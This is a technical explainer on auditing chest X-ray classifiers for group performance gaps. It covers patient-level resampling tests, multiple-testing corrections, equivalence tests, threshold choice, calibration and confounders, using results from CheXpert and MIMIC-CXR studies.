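The test used by Lotfinia and colleagues keeps all the images, needs no formula for the standard error, and works for any number of groups.

1. Compute each group's AUROC and the group gap on the full test set.
2. Draw patients at random from the test set until the new sample has as many patients as the original. The same patient can be drawn more than once, and brings all of their images each time.
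3. Compute each group's AUROC in the new sample and subtract that group's AUROC on the full test set.
4. Subtract the smallest of these differences from the largest. The result is a gap produced by chance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 chance gaps. Their average is the gap expected by chance.
6. Count how many chance gaps are at least as large as the observed one. Add 1 to this count and divide by 1,001 to get the p value.

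Step 3, recentring, makes this a test by removing any real difference between the groups and leaving only the sampling error. Suppose three groups have AUROCs of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.84, so the observed gap is 0.04. In one redrawn sample, the values are 0.875, 0.870 and 0.850. Subtracting the original values leaves +0.005, −0.010 and +0.010, so the chance gap is 0.020. If 30 of the 1,000 chance gaps reach 0.04, the p value is 31/1,001, or 0.031. A gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the classifier worked equally well for all three groups.

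Sometimes a redrawn sample contains no images with the finding from a small group, so that group's AUROC can't be computed. The test drops these samples and reduces the divisor in step 6 to match.

Lotfinia and colleagues also report a critical value, which is the average chance gap plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the chance gaps. An observed gap above this value will usually have a p value below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. Auditors should always report the critical value because it shows how large a gap had to be for the test to detect it.

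The classifier stays the same throughout, so the p value reflects only the choice of test patients. Retraining the network from a different random start could also change the group AUROCs. That doesn't matter to a hospital buying one finished product, but a researcher comparing training methods needs to train each network several times.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared patient resampling with a test that treats every image as independent. They shuffled the recorded races among patients 100 times, so that any remaining race gap was due to chance. After each shuffle, they tested two encoders on all 13 findings. A sound test should give a p value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

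| Measure | p below 0.05 when counting images | p below 0.05 when resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| FPR | 52.0% | 5.2% |

An auditor who counted images would thus report a race gap in FPR about half the time even if the race labels were meaningless. Patient resampling would find such a false gap close to 5% of the time on all three measures, though still slightly too often for AUROC.

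### Correcting for many tests

An audit of 13 findings by sex, age and race involves 39 tests. If the classifier had no real gaps and the tests were independent, there would be an 86% chance that at least one p value fell below 0.05. Tests on the same patients are not independent, so this figure is only rough, but auditors still need to correct for multiple testing.

Three corrections for multiple testing are common, and they can give different answers. Suppose the p values for five findings are 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The Bonferroni correction compares each one with 0.05/5, or 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure, so the first two are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5 and so on, and treats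 every p value up to the largest one that passes as significant, which gives the first three.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false alarms but limits their expected share of the significant results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Bonferroni, Sutariya and Petersen use Holm, and Lotfinia and colleagues use Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm seems the best choice for a short list of findings fixed in advance, because a single false claim that a product is unfair can do real damage, and Holm never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening many classifiers when someone will follow up on the gaps it finds.

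Auditors can also run fewer tests. Comparing every pair among four race groups takes six tests per finding, while comparing each group with all other patients takes four, and testing the overall gap takes one. If the overall test is significant, the auditor still has to compare individual groups.

The meval toolbox automates much of this work. It takes a table of predictions, correct answers and patient details, then compares each group with the rest. Its test repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recomputes the difference in AUROC divided by its standard error. Dividing by the standard error is important because shuffling alone tests whether two groups are alike in every respect, and groups with the same AUROC can differ in prevalence or size. The test as Sutariya and Petersen describe it treats each row as a separate case, so for CheXpert the auditor should either give it one image per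 patient or resample by patient instead.

Sutariya and Petersen tested a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR as an example and found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for No Finding. But their test set had only about 35 No Finding images per group. At the network's average AUROC of 0.79, the standard error in each group would be nearly 0.05, so only a very large gap could have been significant.

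### AUROC gaps on CheXpert

Lotfinia and colleagues ran the most thorough test of AUROC gaps on CheXpert, combining nine public encoders with 13 findings to make 117 classifiers. Three encoders were trained on medical images and six on general ones. The CheXpert test set has 29,318 images from 9,810 patients. The table gives the median racial gap across the 117 classifiers for each hospital.

| | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance | Critical value | Significant gaps |
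|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0 of 117 |

On CheXpert, the typical race gap was almost exactly what chance would produce. This is better evidence than the absence of significant results, because real gaps in many of the classifiers would have pushed the median above the chance value even if no single gap was large enough to be significant. (Many of the same classifiers did differ significantly by race in FPR at the shared decision threshold.)

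The result for MIMIC-CXR is less clear. The median gap exceeded the chance value by 0.014, so there may be small real gaps. However, all 117 classifiers were tested on the same patients, only 325 of whom were Asian. If those 325 happened to be unusually easy or hard to classify, the gap would be wider for every classifier.

The correction for multiple tests also limits what the study could find. It covers 416 models for each hospital, because the team tested another 299 built on encoders that they had trained themselves or left untrained. With 1,000 redrawn samples, no p value can be lower than 1/1,001. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, at least nine of the 416 models would have to reach that minimum before any of them counted as significant. A race gap confined to a single classifier therefore couldn't have been significant, however large it was. Drawing 10,000 samples avoids this problem and takes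 little extra computation. An auditor testing one product on a dozen findings wouldn't face it even with 1,000.

No sex gap in AUROC was significant on CheXpert either. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, 8 of 54 classifiers had a significant sex gap. Seven of the eight detect cardiomegaly, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. So the test can detect quite small gaps when both groups contain thousands of patients.

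The gap between age bands, by contrast, was significant in 64 of the 117 classifiers when averaged over the hospitals. Those 64 do separate sick from healthy patients better at some ages than at others, though the average is not a result for CheXpert alone.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked AUROC gaps that other researchers had published, using only the reported values and group sizes. Of 34 gaps from several kinds of medical imaging, only one was significant with Hanley and McNeil's formula, and none was with the cautious upper limit. Glocker and colleagues' race gap for pleural effusion on CheXpert was 0.02, about twice the 0.009 expected by chance, but its corrected p value was 0.16. The calculation used AUROCs rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded gap could have been anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03.

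### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A gap can fail to reach significance because the groups are alike or because the test set is too small to show that they differ. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing the two one of the most widespread errors in science. The mistake is easy to make in a fairness audit because the groups of most concern are often the smallest.

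Lotfinia and colleagues tested how often their method misses a real gap. They shuffled the patients' race labels, then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group, which made the classifier worse for those patients. When the noise raised the median AUROC gap to 0.042, only 25% of the tests gave a p value below 0.05, compared with 64% at a median gap of 0.078. The method would therefore miss a gap of 0.04 about three times in four, even before correction for multiple tests. Their results on CheXpert are good evidence against large race gaps in AUROC, but weak evidence against gaps of 0.03 or 0.04.

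An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the auditor has to show that the groups are equivalent. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a true difference at least that large in either direction. In the simple method that Tomek and colleagues describe, the auditor can call the groups equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

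For No Finding, Glocker and colleagues' AUROC is 0.01 higher for Black patients than for White patients. The standard error of this difference is 0.0136 (the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors). Adding 18% as a rough allowance for repeated images raises it to 0.016, which gives a 90% interval from −0.016 to 0.036. With a margin of 0.05, the two AUROCs are equivalent. With a margin of 0.02, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both negligible differences and ones that matter. The result of an ordinary significance test would be "not significant" in either case.

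The auditor must therefore set the margin before seeing the results, and justify it. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy to compare racial groups. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* uses the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment practice and requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of another's, but it recommends adjusting the margin to each application. For AUROC, the four-fifths rule would be far too lenient, because it would count 0.88 and 0.71 as equivalent. A margin of 0.05 is also fairly lenient, since a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 12% to 17%.

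Even generous equivalence margins can be hard to meet. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a study of a network that detects obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays, made 54 comparisons by sex, age and ethnicity. After Holm's correction, 13 differences were significant, and no comparison met an equivalence margin of 0.05. The study required the 95% interval to lie within the margin, which is stricter than the usual rule. The other 41 comparisons showed neither a difference nor equivalence, but an audit that tested only for differences might have described them all as fair.

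This matters for regulation because a developer who collects few images of Black patients is likely to pass an ordinary test and fail an equivalence test. Companies that claim their product works equally well for every group should have to support the claim with an equivalence test. Someone who accuses a product of being unfair must show that the gap exceeds the margin. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides methods for both tasks, called certifying and flagging.

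Auditors can calculate in advance how many images they need. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) explains how to choose the total and divide it between two groups. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* warns that a study often can't be large enough for every measure, and recommends naming a few primary measures beforehand.

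CheXpert illustrates this limit. If the true AUROCs for No Finding were the same for Black and White patients, and the auditor wanted an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.02, the standard error of the difference would have to be 0.0068, half its present value. With the same number of White patients, that would take about 2,000 No Finding images from Black patients, even if every image were an independent case. Glocker and colleagues' whole sample, including training images, contains 964 such images. For pleural effusion the same margin is achievable, but the auditor would need about two and a half times as many Black patients as the test set contains, after the same allowance for repeated images. CheXpert would have that many available for testing only if the classifier had been trained on other data.

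## Checking error rates at the decision threshold

Once a hospital acts on a classifier's scores, a patient's care depends on whether their score is above or below the decision threshold. Two groups can have the same AUROC but quite different rates of missed disease and false alarms at that threshold.

Suppose the network's scores for pleural effusion, before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for images without an effusion and 1.59 for images with one. A random image with an effusion then scores higher than a random image without one 87% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.87. At a threshold of 0.84, the FPR is 0.20 and the sensitivity is 0.77. Suppose also that a second group's scores are all 0.25 higher.

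| | AUROC | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Second group | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The shift doesn't change the order of images within the group, so the AUROC stays the same, but more images now cross the threshold. In the second group, the classifier detects 7 more of every 100 effusions and raises 8 more false alarms per 100 images without an effusion. If the label were No Finding, the same shift would make the classifier mislabel 8 more of every 100 sick patients as healthy.

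### Error rates in published audits

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of the three, and found sensitivity gaps in every dataset. On CheXpert, the gap between men and women averaged 0.062 over the 14 labels. The gap between age groups averaged 0.270, and the gap for No Finding reached 0.604.

The sex gap had no consistent direction. Women had the lower sensitivity for 7 of the 13 findings other than No Finding, which is about what chance would give. The age gap is harder to dismiss, but some of it is probably due to chance. The gap is across five groups, and only about 190 of the 22,274 test images came from patients under 20, so a rare finding would have had a handful of positive images in that group. The paper's confidence intervals come from training each network five times, so they do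 not include the uncertainty due to the choice of test patients.

Sensitivity alone also can't show whether a group with more detected disease has more false alarms. In their 2021 audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured both kinds of error for No Finding. Its FPR, which they called the underdiagnosis rate, is the share of sick patients called healthy. The opposite error, overdiagnosis, is calling a healthy patient sick. They considered underdiagnosis worse than naming the wrong disease, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor who may correct it.

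On CheXpert, women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men, and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rate of any age group. The same groups had the lowest overdiagnosis rates. However, the ranking by sex does not show the size of the difference, since one of two groups must come out higher even if the gap is tiny. Glocker and colleagues later found an FPR of 0.20 for No Finding in both men and women on CheXpert. They used a different sample and threshold, but the result suggests that any excess among women is small or depends on how the auditor sets up the test.

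Glocker and colleagues could also compare racial groups. For each label, they chose a single threshold that gave an FPR of 0.20 over all patients. These are the results on the original test set, including Youden's *J* (sensitivity minus FPR).

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | FPR | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, White | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| No Finding, Asian | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
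| No Finding, Black | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Pleural effusion, White | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Pleural effusion, Asian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Pleural effusion, Black | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The AUROCs for Black and White patients are almost identical, but the error rates differ. Among images without the No Finding label, the network classified 23% of those from Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% of those from White patients. It also missed 29% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 23% in White patients.

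Glocker and colleagues computed their confidence intervals as if images of the same patient were independent. Widening the standard errors by the factors Lotfinia and colleagues measured for repeated images (about 2.1 for FPR and 1.4 for sensitivity) makes the two differences for No Finding about 1.6 standard errors each, so they could be due to chance. The differences for pleural effusion are about 2.6 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that this network underdiagnoses Black patients on CheXpert is therefore weaker than the evidence that it misses more of their effusions. On MIMIC-CXR, which has many more Black patients, the FPR for No Finding was 0.25 for Black patients and 0.19 for White patients, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

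Results from Lotfinia and colleagues show that this pattern is common. They tested the same 117 classifiers in which they had found no significant race gap in AUROC.

| | Median race gap in FPR | Gap expected by chance | Significant race gaps | Significant sex gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 | 55 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 | 93 of 117 |

In a typical classifier on CheXpert, the racial group with the highest FPR had 6 more false positives per 100 images without the finding than the group with the lowest. On CheXpert, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.03 in either FPR or AUROC, and only the FPR gap was clearly larger than that. The difference is therefore not explained by FPR being measured more precisely. The FPR gaps appeared even with an untrained encoder that had random weights.

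No race gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital. If the groups' scores differ by a shift, their sensitivity should differ too, so the gaps were probably not significant because small groups have too few images with each finding. On CheXpert, the direction of the differences supports this explanation only weakly. Black patients had the lowest FPR in 68 of the 117 classifiers and the lowest sensitivity in 69, but a single group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in only 48, not far above the 39 expected if the two orders were unrelated. The support is stronger on MIMIC-CXR, where a single group had both in 60 classifiers, against 29 expected.

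Of the published gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues rechecked, only one of the 34 in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of the 49 in sensitivity or false positive rate.

### Does the opposite movement of errors show underdiagnosis?

Researchers disagree about what these gaps mean. If a classifier were simply less accurate for women, it would call more sick women healthy and more healthy women sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead found that groups with more of the first error had fewer of the second, and concluded that this was "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for No Finding in a newer model trained on images and text together.

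Glocker and colleagues answer that most such differences do not make the classifier worse for a group, because a higher FPR usually comes with a higher sensitivity and Youden's *J* hardly changes. They do consider the classifier worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, partly because the disadvantage remained after they resampled the test set to balance age and prevalence. They also accept that a consistently higher FPR for No Finding would make some patients more likely to go undiagnosed.

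Random noise alone cannot explain the direction of the errors, but the direction is not enough to determine why one group's scores are higher. Any upward shift in the scores for No Finding increases underdiagnosis and reduces overdiagnosis. A shift also fits the effusion results. If the normal model at the start of this section is adjusted to match White patients' error rates, lowering every score by 0.19 standard deviations gives an FPR of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.71, the same as for Black patients.

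Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, give differences in prevalence as one reason for such shifts. In CheXpert, 9% of images of Black women over 40 are labelled No Finding, compared with 21% for Black women under 40, so the odds of being healthy are 2.7 times as high in the younger group. Suppose an image would justify a No Finding score of 0.20 for an older woman. A classifier that recognises signs of youth, and is otherwise equally uncertain, should give the same appearance a score of 0.40 in a younger woman. With a threshold of 0.30, it would call only the younger woman healthy. Her higher score is a reasonable estimate of the probability that she is healthy, but it also makes the classifier more likely to miss disease if she is sick.

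Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that groups should have equal underdiagnosis rates even when prevalence differs, because a classifier that misses more disease in one group disadvantages that group. This seems right as a judgement about outcomes, since a sick woman of 30 does not benefit from other women her age being healthy.

Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection is that the labels may contain underdiagnosis. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, the test labels contain the same mistakes. An audit would then count a classifier as correct when it repeats those mistakes and wrong when it finds the overlooked disease, so an unfair classifier could show no gap. Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the underdiagnosis argument, which holds only if the test labels are correct. The training labels come from the same reports,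 so they would be correct too, and the classifier would have no labelling bias to learn.

The contradiction is less damaging than it sounds, because a classifier can become biased in other ways, such as by training on too few examples of a group. A fair classifier that finds overlooked disease would not produce the pattern in the 2021 audit either, because its disagreements with the labels would count as overdiagnosis, and women and younger patients were overdiagnosed least. But the pattern could come from a classifier that had learned the radiologists' mistakes, or from a real difference in prevalence. We can't tell from the error rates which of these explanations is right.

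Glocker and colleagues also tested a network trained on MIMIC-CXR on the CheXpert images. Its error rates for Black patients were nearly the same as those of the network trained on CheXpert, with an FPR of 0.23 for No Finding and a sensitivity of 0.69 for pleural effusion. They suggest that the make-up of the test set, rather than the training data, may cause the differences. However, the CheXpert labeler also produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR, and radiologists at both hospitals could tend to miss the same findings. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also warn against attributing a gap to group membership before accounting for other differences between patients.

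### What Youden's *J* leaves out

Youden's *J* is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. In the example with normally distributed scores, it is 0.57 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, so the shift barely changes it. This makes *J* useful for a first check. If two groups have different error rates but similar values of *J*, the classifier probably separates sick from healthy patients about equally well in both, but with a different balance of false positives and false negatives.

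But *J* can't show whether the trade is good for patients. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that comparing thresholds by *J* amounts to giving each type of error a weight that depends on prevalence. The more common a finding is, the less a missed case counts compared with a false alarm. The two errors count equally only when exactly half the images show the finding.

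For No Finding in Black patients, *J* weights errors in a way few doctors would accept. The test set has 312 images of Black patients with this label and 2,434 without it, so one percentage point of sensitivity represents about 3 images, while one percentage point of FPR represents about 24. Since *J* weights the two points equally, calling one healthy patient sick counts as about 8 times as bad as calling one sick patient healthy.

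Counting the errors is a better test. The table compares the number of errors the network made on Black patients' images with the number it would have made at White patients' error rates.

| | Disease missed in Black patients | False alarms in Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 73 more images | 16 fewer images |
| Pleural effusion | 54 more images | 92 fewer images |

For No Finding, the balance of missed illnesses and false alarms is worse for Black patients than for White patients unless a false alarm is nearly five times as harmful as a missed illness. Yet *J* is higher for Black patients (0.61 against 0.59). For pleural effusion, the balance is worse for Black patients if missing an effusion is more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely in an emergency department, but it is less clear for a patient whose doctors already know about a small effusion.

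These counts support Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' account of what happens to patients, at least where the underlying difference is real. "Differently, not worse" can accurately describe how well a classifier ranks images, but hospitals also use its decisions. The counts do not establish that the classifier learned to underdiagnose a group, which is a claim about causes.

A "healthy" call can be more reliable for groups with more underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often patients called healthy were sick, and this share tended to be lower for women and younger patients, who were underdiagnosed more often. Glocker and colleagues' results show the same pattern by race. Of the images that their network called healthy, 73% of those from White patients and 68% of those from Black patients lacked the No Finding label. A "healthy" call is slightly more reliable for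 a Black patient because a larger share of Black patients' images carry the No Finding label, even though a sick Black patient is more likely than a sick White patient to be called healthy.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

By those figures, about seven in ten "healthy" calls would be wrong, so no hospital could use this threshold to rule out disease. Glocker and colleagues chose an FPR of 0.20 to compare groups, not to treat patients. Both audits by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1, and Lotfinia and colleagues set theirs at a sensitivity of 0.80. None of them based the threshold on the harm that each kind of error does.

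The choice of threshold matters because the size of the gap depends on it. In the normal example, a threshold that gives the first group an FPR of 0.05 gives the second group 0.08, a gap of 0.03. A threshold that gives the first group 0.50 gives the second 0.60, so the same shift produces a gap more than three times as large. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that a threshold can shrink the gap simply by giving everyone the same label, and at the extremes the gap disappears. An auditor should be suspicious of a product whose groups have similar error rates only at thresholds where it calls almost nobody, or almost everybody, positive.

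For a classifier with calibrated scores, the costs of the errors determine the threshold. If an image scores *s*, calling it positive risks a false alarm with probability 1 − *s*, and calling it negative risks a missed case with probability *s*. A positive call does less expected harm when

*s* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed effusion is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Doctors may find it hard to name an exact ratio, but Smits argues that they don't need one and can start by judging which error is more important to avoid. The auditor can calculate thresholds for several plausible ratios, such as two, four and eight, and check whether the same group has worse error rates at each threshold.

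The ratio should normally be the same for every group. Choosing each sex's threshold by *J* would imply that a missed lung cancer matters more in the sex where the disease is rarer, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who thinks so. If a classifier has no intended use yet, Smits recommends reporting AUROC without choosing a threshold. That is sensible for a developer, but an auditor of a research model can still report error rates at a few thresholds to show what could happen in use.

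Lowering a threshold reduces missed disease but creates more work for radiologists. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this for rare findings on MIMIC-CXR in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*. They kept one network's scores fixed and compared three sets of thresholds. The first set maximised F1. The other two minimised missed disease in the worst-off group while requiring at least 10% and 5% of positive calls, respectively, to be correct on the validation images.

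| Rule for the threshold | Rare findings missed | Positive calls per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 87% | 6.4 |
| At least 10% of calls correct | 81% | 7.1 |
| At least 5% of calls correct | 74% | 19.3 |

The last rule also reduced the share missed in the worst-off racial group from 95% to 88%. The ranking of the images was the same under every rule, so the improvement could not have appeared in any measure based on ranking. But the last rule roughly tripled the number of calls that someone had to check, and the network still missed most of the rare findings. The middle rule looks like the better choice because it caught some of the missed disease with little extra work.

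The auditor should use the threshold the product will use. If none has been set, the auditor should choose one on validation images and fix it before looking at any group's test results. The report should state the threshold and the reason for it, then give each group's sensitivity, FPR, share of positive calls that are correct, and the number of images used to calculate each figure. Hospitals can interpret the results more easily if the report also gives missed cases per 100 images with the finding and positive calls per 100 images overall. Zhang and colleagues also report sensitivity at a fixed specificity, since doctors often find it easier to name a tolerable false alarm rate than a score threshold.

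The auditor should test these gaps in error rates by resampling patients, and mark the shared threshold on each group's ROC curve. If the curves coincide but the marked points differ, the gap comes from the threshold, and a developer might address it by, for example, setting a separate threshold for each group. If one group's curve lies below the others, no choice of threshold will give that group the same error rates as the others without making the classifier worse for another group.

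### Calibration in each group

Calibration can help explain a shift in the scores. Suppose the classifier gives Black patients lower scores for pleural effusion. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, the shared threshold treats patients with the same estimated risk alike. If the scores are too low for Black patients, a Black patient needs a higher true risk than a White patient to get a positive call. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that when calibration differs between groups, a single score threshold corresponds to different thresholds on the true risk.

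The effusion results on CheXpert are compatible with good calibration. In the test set, 33% of Black patients' images and 41% of White patients' images show an effusion. In the normal model, a classifier that separated both groups equally well and was calibrated in each would give Black patients scores about 0.22 standard deviations lower than White patients. A shift of 0.19 reproduces their error rates. The comparison is only an indication of good calibration, because it depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and on rounded error rates. The scores themselves would allow a direct test of calibration.

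To check calibration, the auditor sorts each group's images by score into perhaps ten bins. In each bin, the average score should match the share of images with the finding. The auditor plots one against the other to get the group's calibration curve. The average absolute difference between the two, weighted by the number of images in each bin, is the expected calibration error. As with the AUROC gap, sampling error keeps this figure above zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, and raises it most in the smallest groups. The auditor should use fewer bins for small groups and compute confidence intervals for the curves by resampling patients.

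The expected calibration error does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* therefore also fits a slope and an intercept for each sex. The method converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), and fits

log-odds of the finding = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. Fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept measures the overall bias, and a negative intercept then means the scores are too high. With an intercept of −0.4, for example, a score of 0.30 corresponds to a true risk of about 22%. If the intercept were −0.4 for women and 0 for men, the same score would overstate the risk only for women.

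Auditors need to check how the developer trained the classifier before they interpret poor calibration. Lotfinia and colleagues gave rare findings extra weight in training, so that images with the finding counted as much in total as images without it. For a finding in 10% of the training images, a score of 0.50 from such a classifier corresponds to a risk of about 10%, not 50%. The weighting shifts scores in every group, and recalibrating them on validation images easily corrects this. The auditor can then check whether the remaining miscalibration differs between groups, which a single calibration curve for all patients won't show. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), for instance, compares several models' performance between groups but plots their calibration only for all images together.

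On MIMIC-CXR, Zhang and colleagues found that their standard classifier overestimated the probability of No Finding, with no significant difference between the groups' calibration curves. But at a shared threshold, it labeled sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick White patients. No Finding is more common among Black patients in this dataset (38% of images against 29%, by Glocker and colleagues' count), so this is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts. The result supports prevalence as an explanation for at least part of the gap, but it does not show that the gap is harmless.

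A classifier can also be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave every Black patient a score of 0.33 for pleural effusion would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which of those patients were more likely to have the condition. The auditor should therefore read each calibration curve together with the group's AUROC.

The check also depends on accurate labels. If radiologists overlook disease in a group, scores that match their reports will understate that group's risk. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing the scores with outcomes that don't depend on radiologists' reports, such as death in hospital. Among patients with the same predicted probability of No Finding, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often. Differences in care or in other illnesses could explain this, so it does not prove that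 their labels were wrong, but it shows that scores that look equally calibrated against the reports can still correspond to different risks in different groups.

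## Accounting for age, prevalence, view and hospital

Black and White patients in CheXpert differ in age and disease prevalence as well as race. In Glocker and colleagues' sample, Black patients are on average 5 years younger than Asian patients and 8 years younger than White patients. Pleural effusion appears in 33% of Black patients' images and 41% of White patients' images. Such differences could produce a gap in error rates even if the classifier gave the same score to any two patients who differed only in race. A confounder is a variable, such as age, that differs between the groups and also affects the result. An auditor who finds a gap should check the obvious confounders before looking for a cause inside the network.

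### How a gap can arise without a difference by race

For No Finding, Glocker and colleagues' network had an FPR of 0.23 for Black patients and 0.20 for White patients. Age alone could account for this. If ages in each group are roughly normally distributed, the reported averages and standard deviations imply that about 60% of White patients' images and 40% of Black patients' images come from people over 60. Suppose the same holds among sick patients, and that the network mistakes 14% of sick patients over 60 for healthy and 29% of younger ones, whatever their race. Then the FPRs are

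White patients: 0.60 × 0.14 + 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.20

Black patients: 0.40 × 0.14 + 0.60 × 0.29 = 0.23

The two age-specific rates are invented, but the direction of the difference between them is realistic, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the most underdiagnosis on CheXpert in patients aged 20 to 40.

The mix of diseases can have a similar effect. In the test set, 44% of the images of sick White patients show an effusion, compared with 37% of those of sick Black patients. If, in both groups, the network mistook for healthy 10% of the images with an effusion and 28% of sick patients' images without one, the FPR would be 0.20 for White patients and 0.21 for Black patients.

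### Balancing the test set

Test-set resampling removes such differences by building a new test set in which the groups are alike. The general procedure has four steps.

1. Divide each race group's test images into cells by age band and finding.
2. Choose one mix of ages and findings for all groups, such as the mix in the whole test set.
3. Draw images at random from the cells until every group has the same number of images and the chosen mix. The same image can appear more than once.
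4. Compute each group's AUROC, sensitivity and FPR on the new test set.

In the age example, if half the sick patients of each race in the test set were over 60, the FPR would be 0.215 for both races.

Glocker and colleagues resampled the data to balance race, age and disease prevalence. The table gives the value for Black patients minus the value for White patients, calculated from the study's rounded results.

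| | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, balanced | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, sensitivity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| No Finding, FPR | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Pleural effusion, sensitivity | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Pleural effusion, FPR | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Pleural effusion, AUROC | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

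For No Finding on CheXpert, the FPR gap disappeared, which suggests that it came mainly from the age and disease mix of the test patients. For pleural effusion, the FPR gap narrowed but the sensitivity gap did not. Out of every 100 effusions, the network still missed 6 more in Black patients than in White patients.

Balancing the prevalence of a finding in the test set doesn't remove every effect of prevalence. Resampling changes the ratio of images with the finding to images without it, but it doesn't change sensitivity or FPR at a given threshold. If a network has learned to associate a certain appearance with fewer effusions, it will still give patients with that appearance lower scores after resampling. The remaining effusion gap could therefore reflect a learned association, smaller effusions in Black patients, label errors, or an unrecorded difference.

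*Apples-to-apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXpert with ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection. It used direct standardisation, weighting the combinations of age and sex in CheXpert to match their shares in the NIH data. The difference in effusion prevalence fell from 28.1 to 19.0 percentage points, so age and sex explained about a third of it. The rest is not necessarily due to labelling, because patients of the same age may be sicker at one hospital than at the other. Similarly, the part of a race gap that remains after adjusting for age is not necessarily an effect of race.

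Confidence intervals on a balanced test set can be too narrow. Glocker and colleagues' 95% interval for the effusion AUROC in Black patients ran from 0.85 to 0.88 on the original test set and from 0.84 to 0.85 on the balanced one. The balanced set was made by resampling, which adds no patients, so the true precision cannot have improved this much. The calculation probably counted repeated copies of an image as new images. An auditor should first resample whole patients, then balance each sample and take the interval from the spread of the resulting AUROCs.

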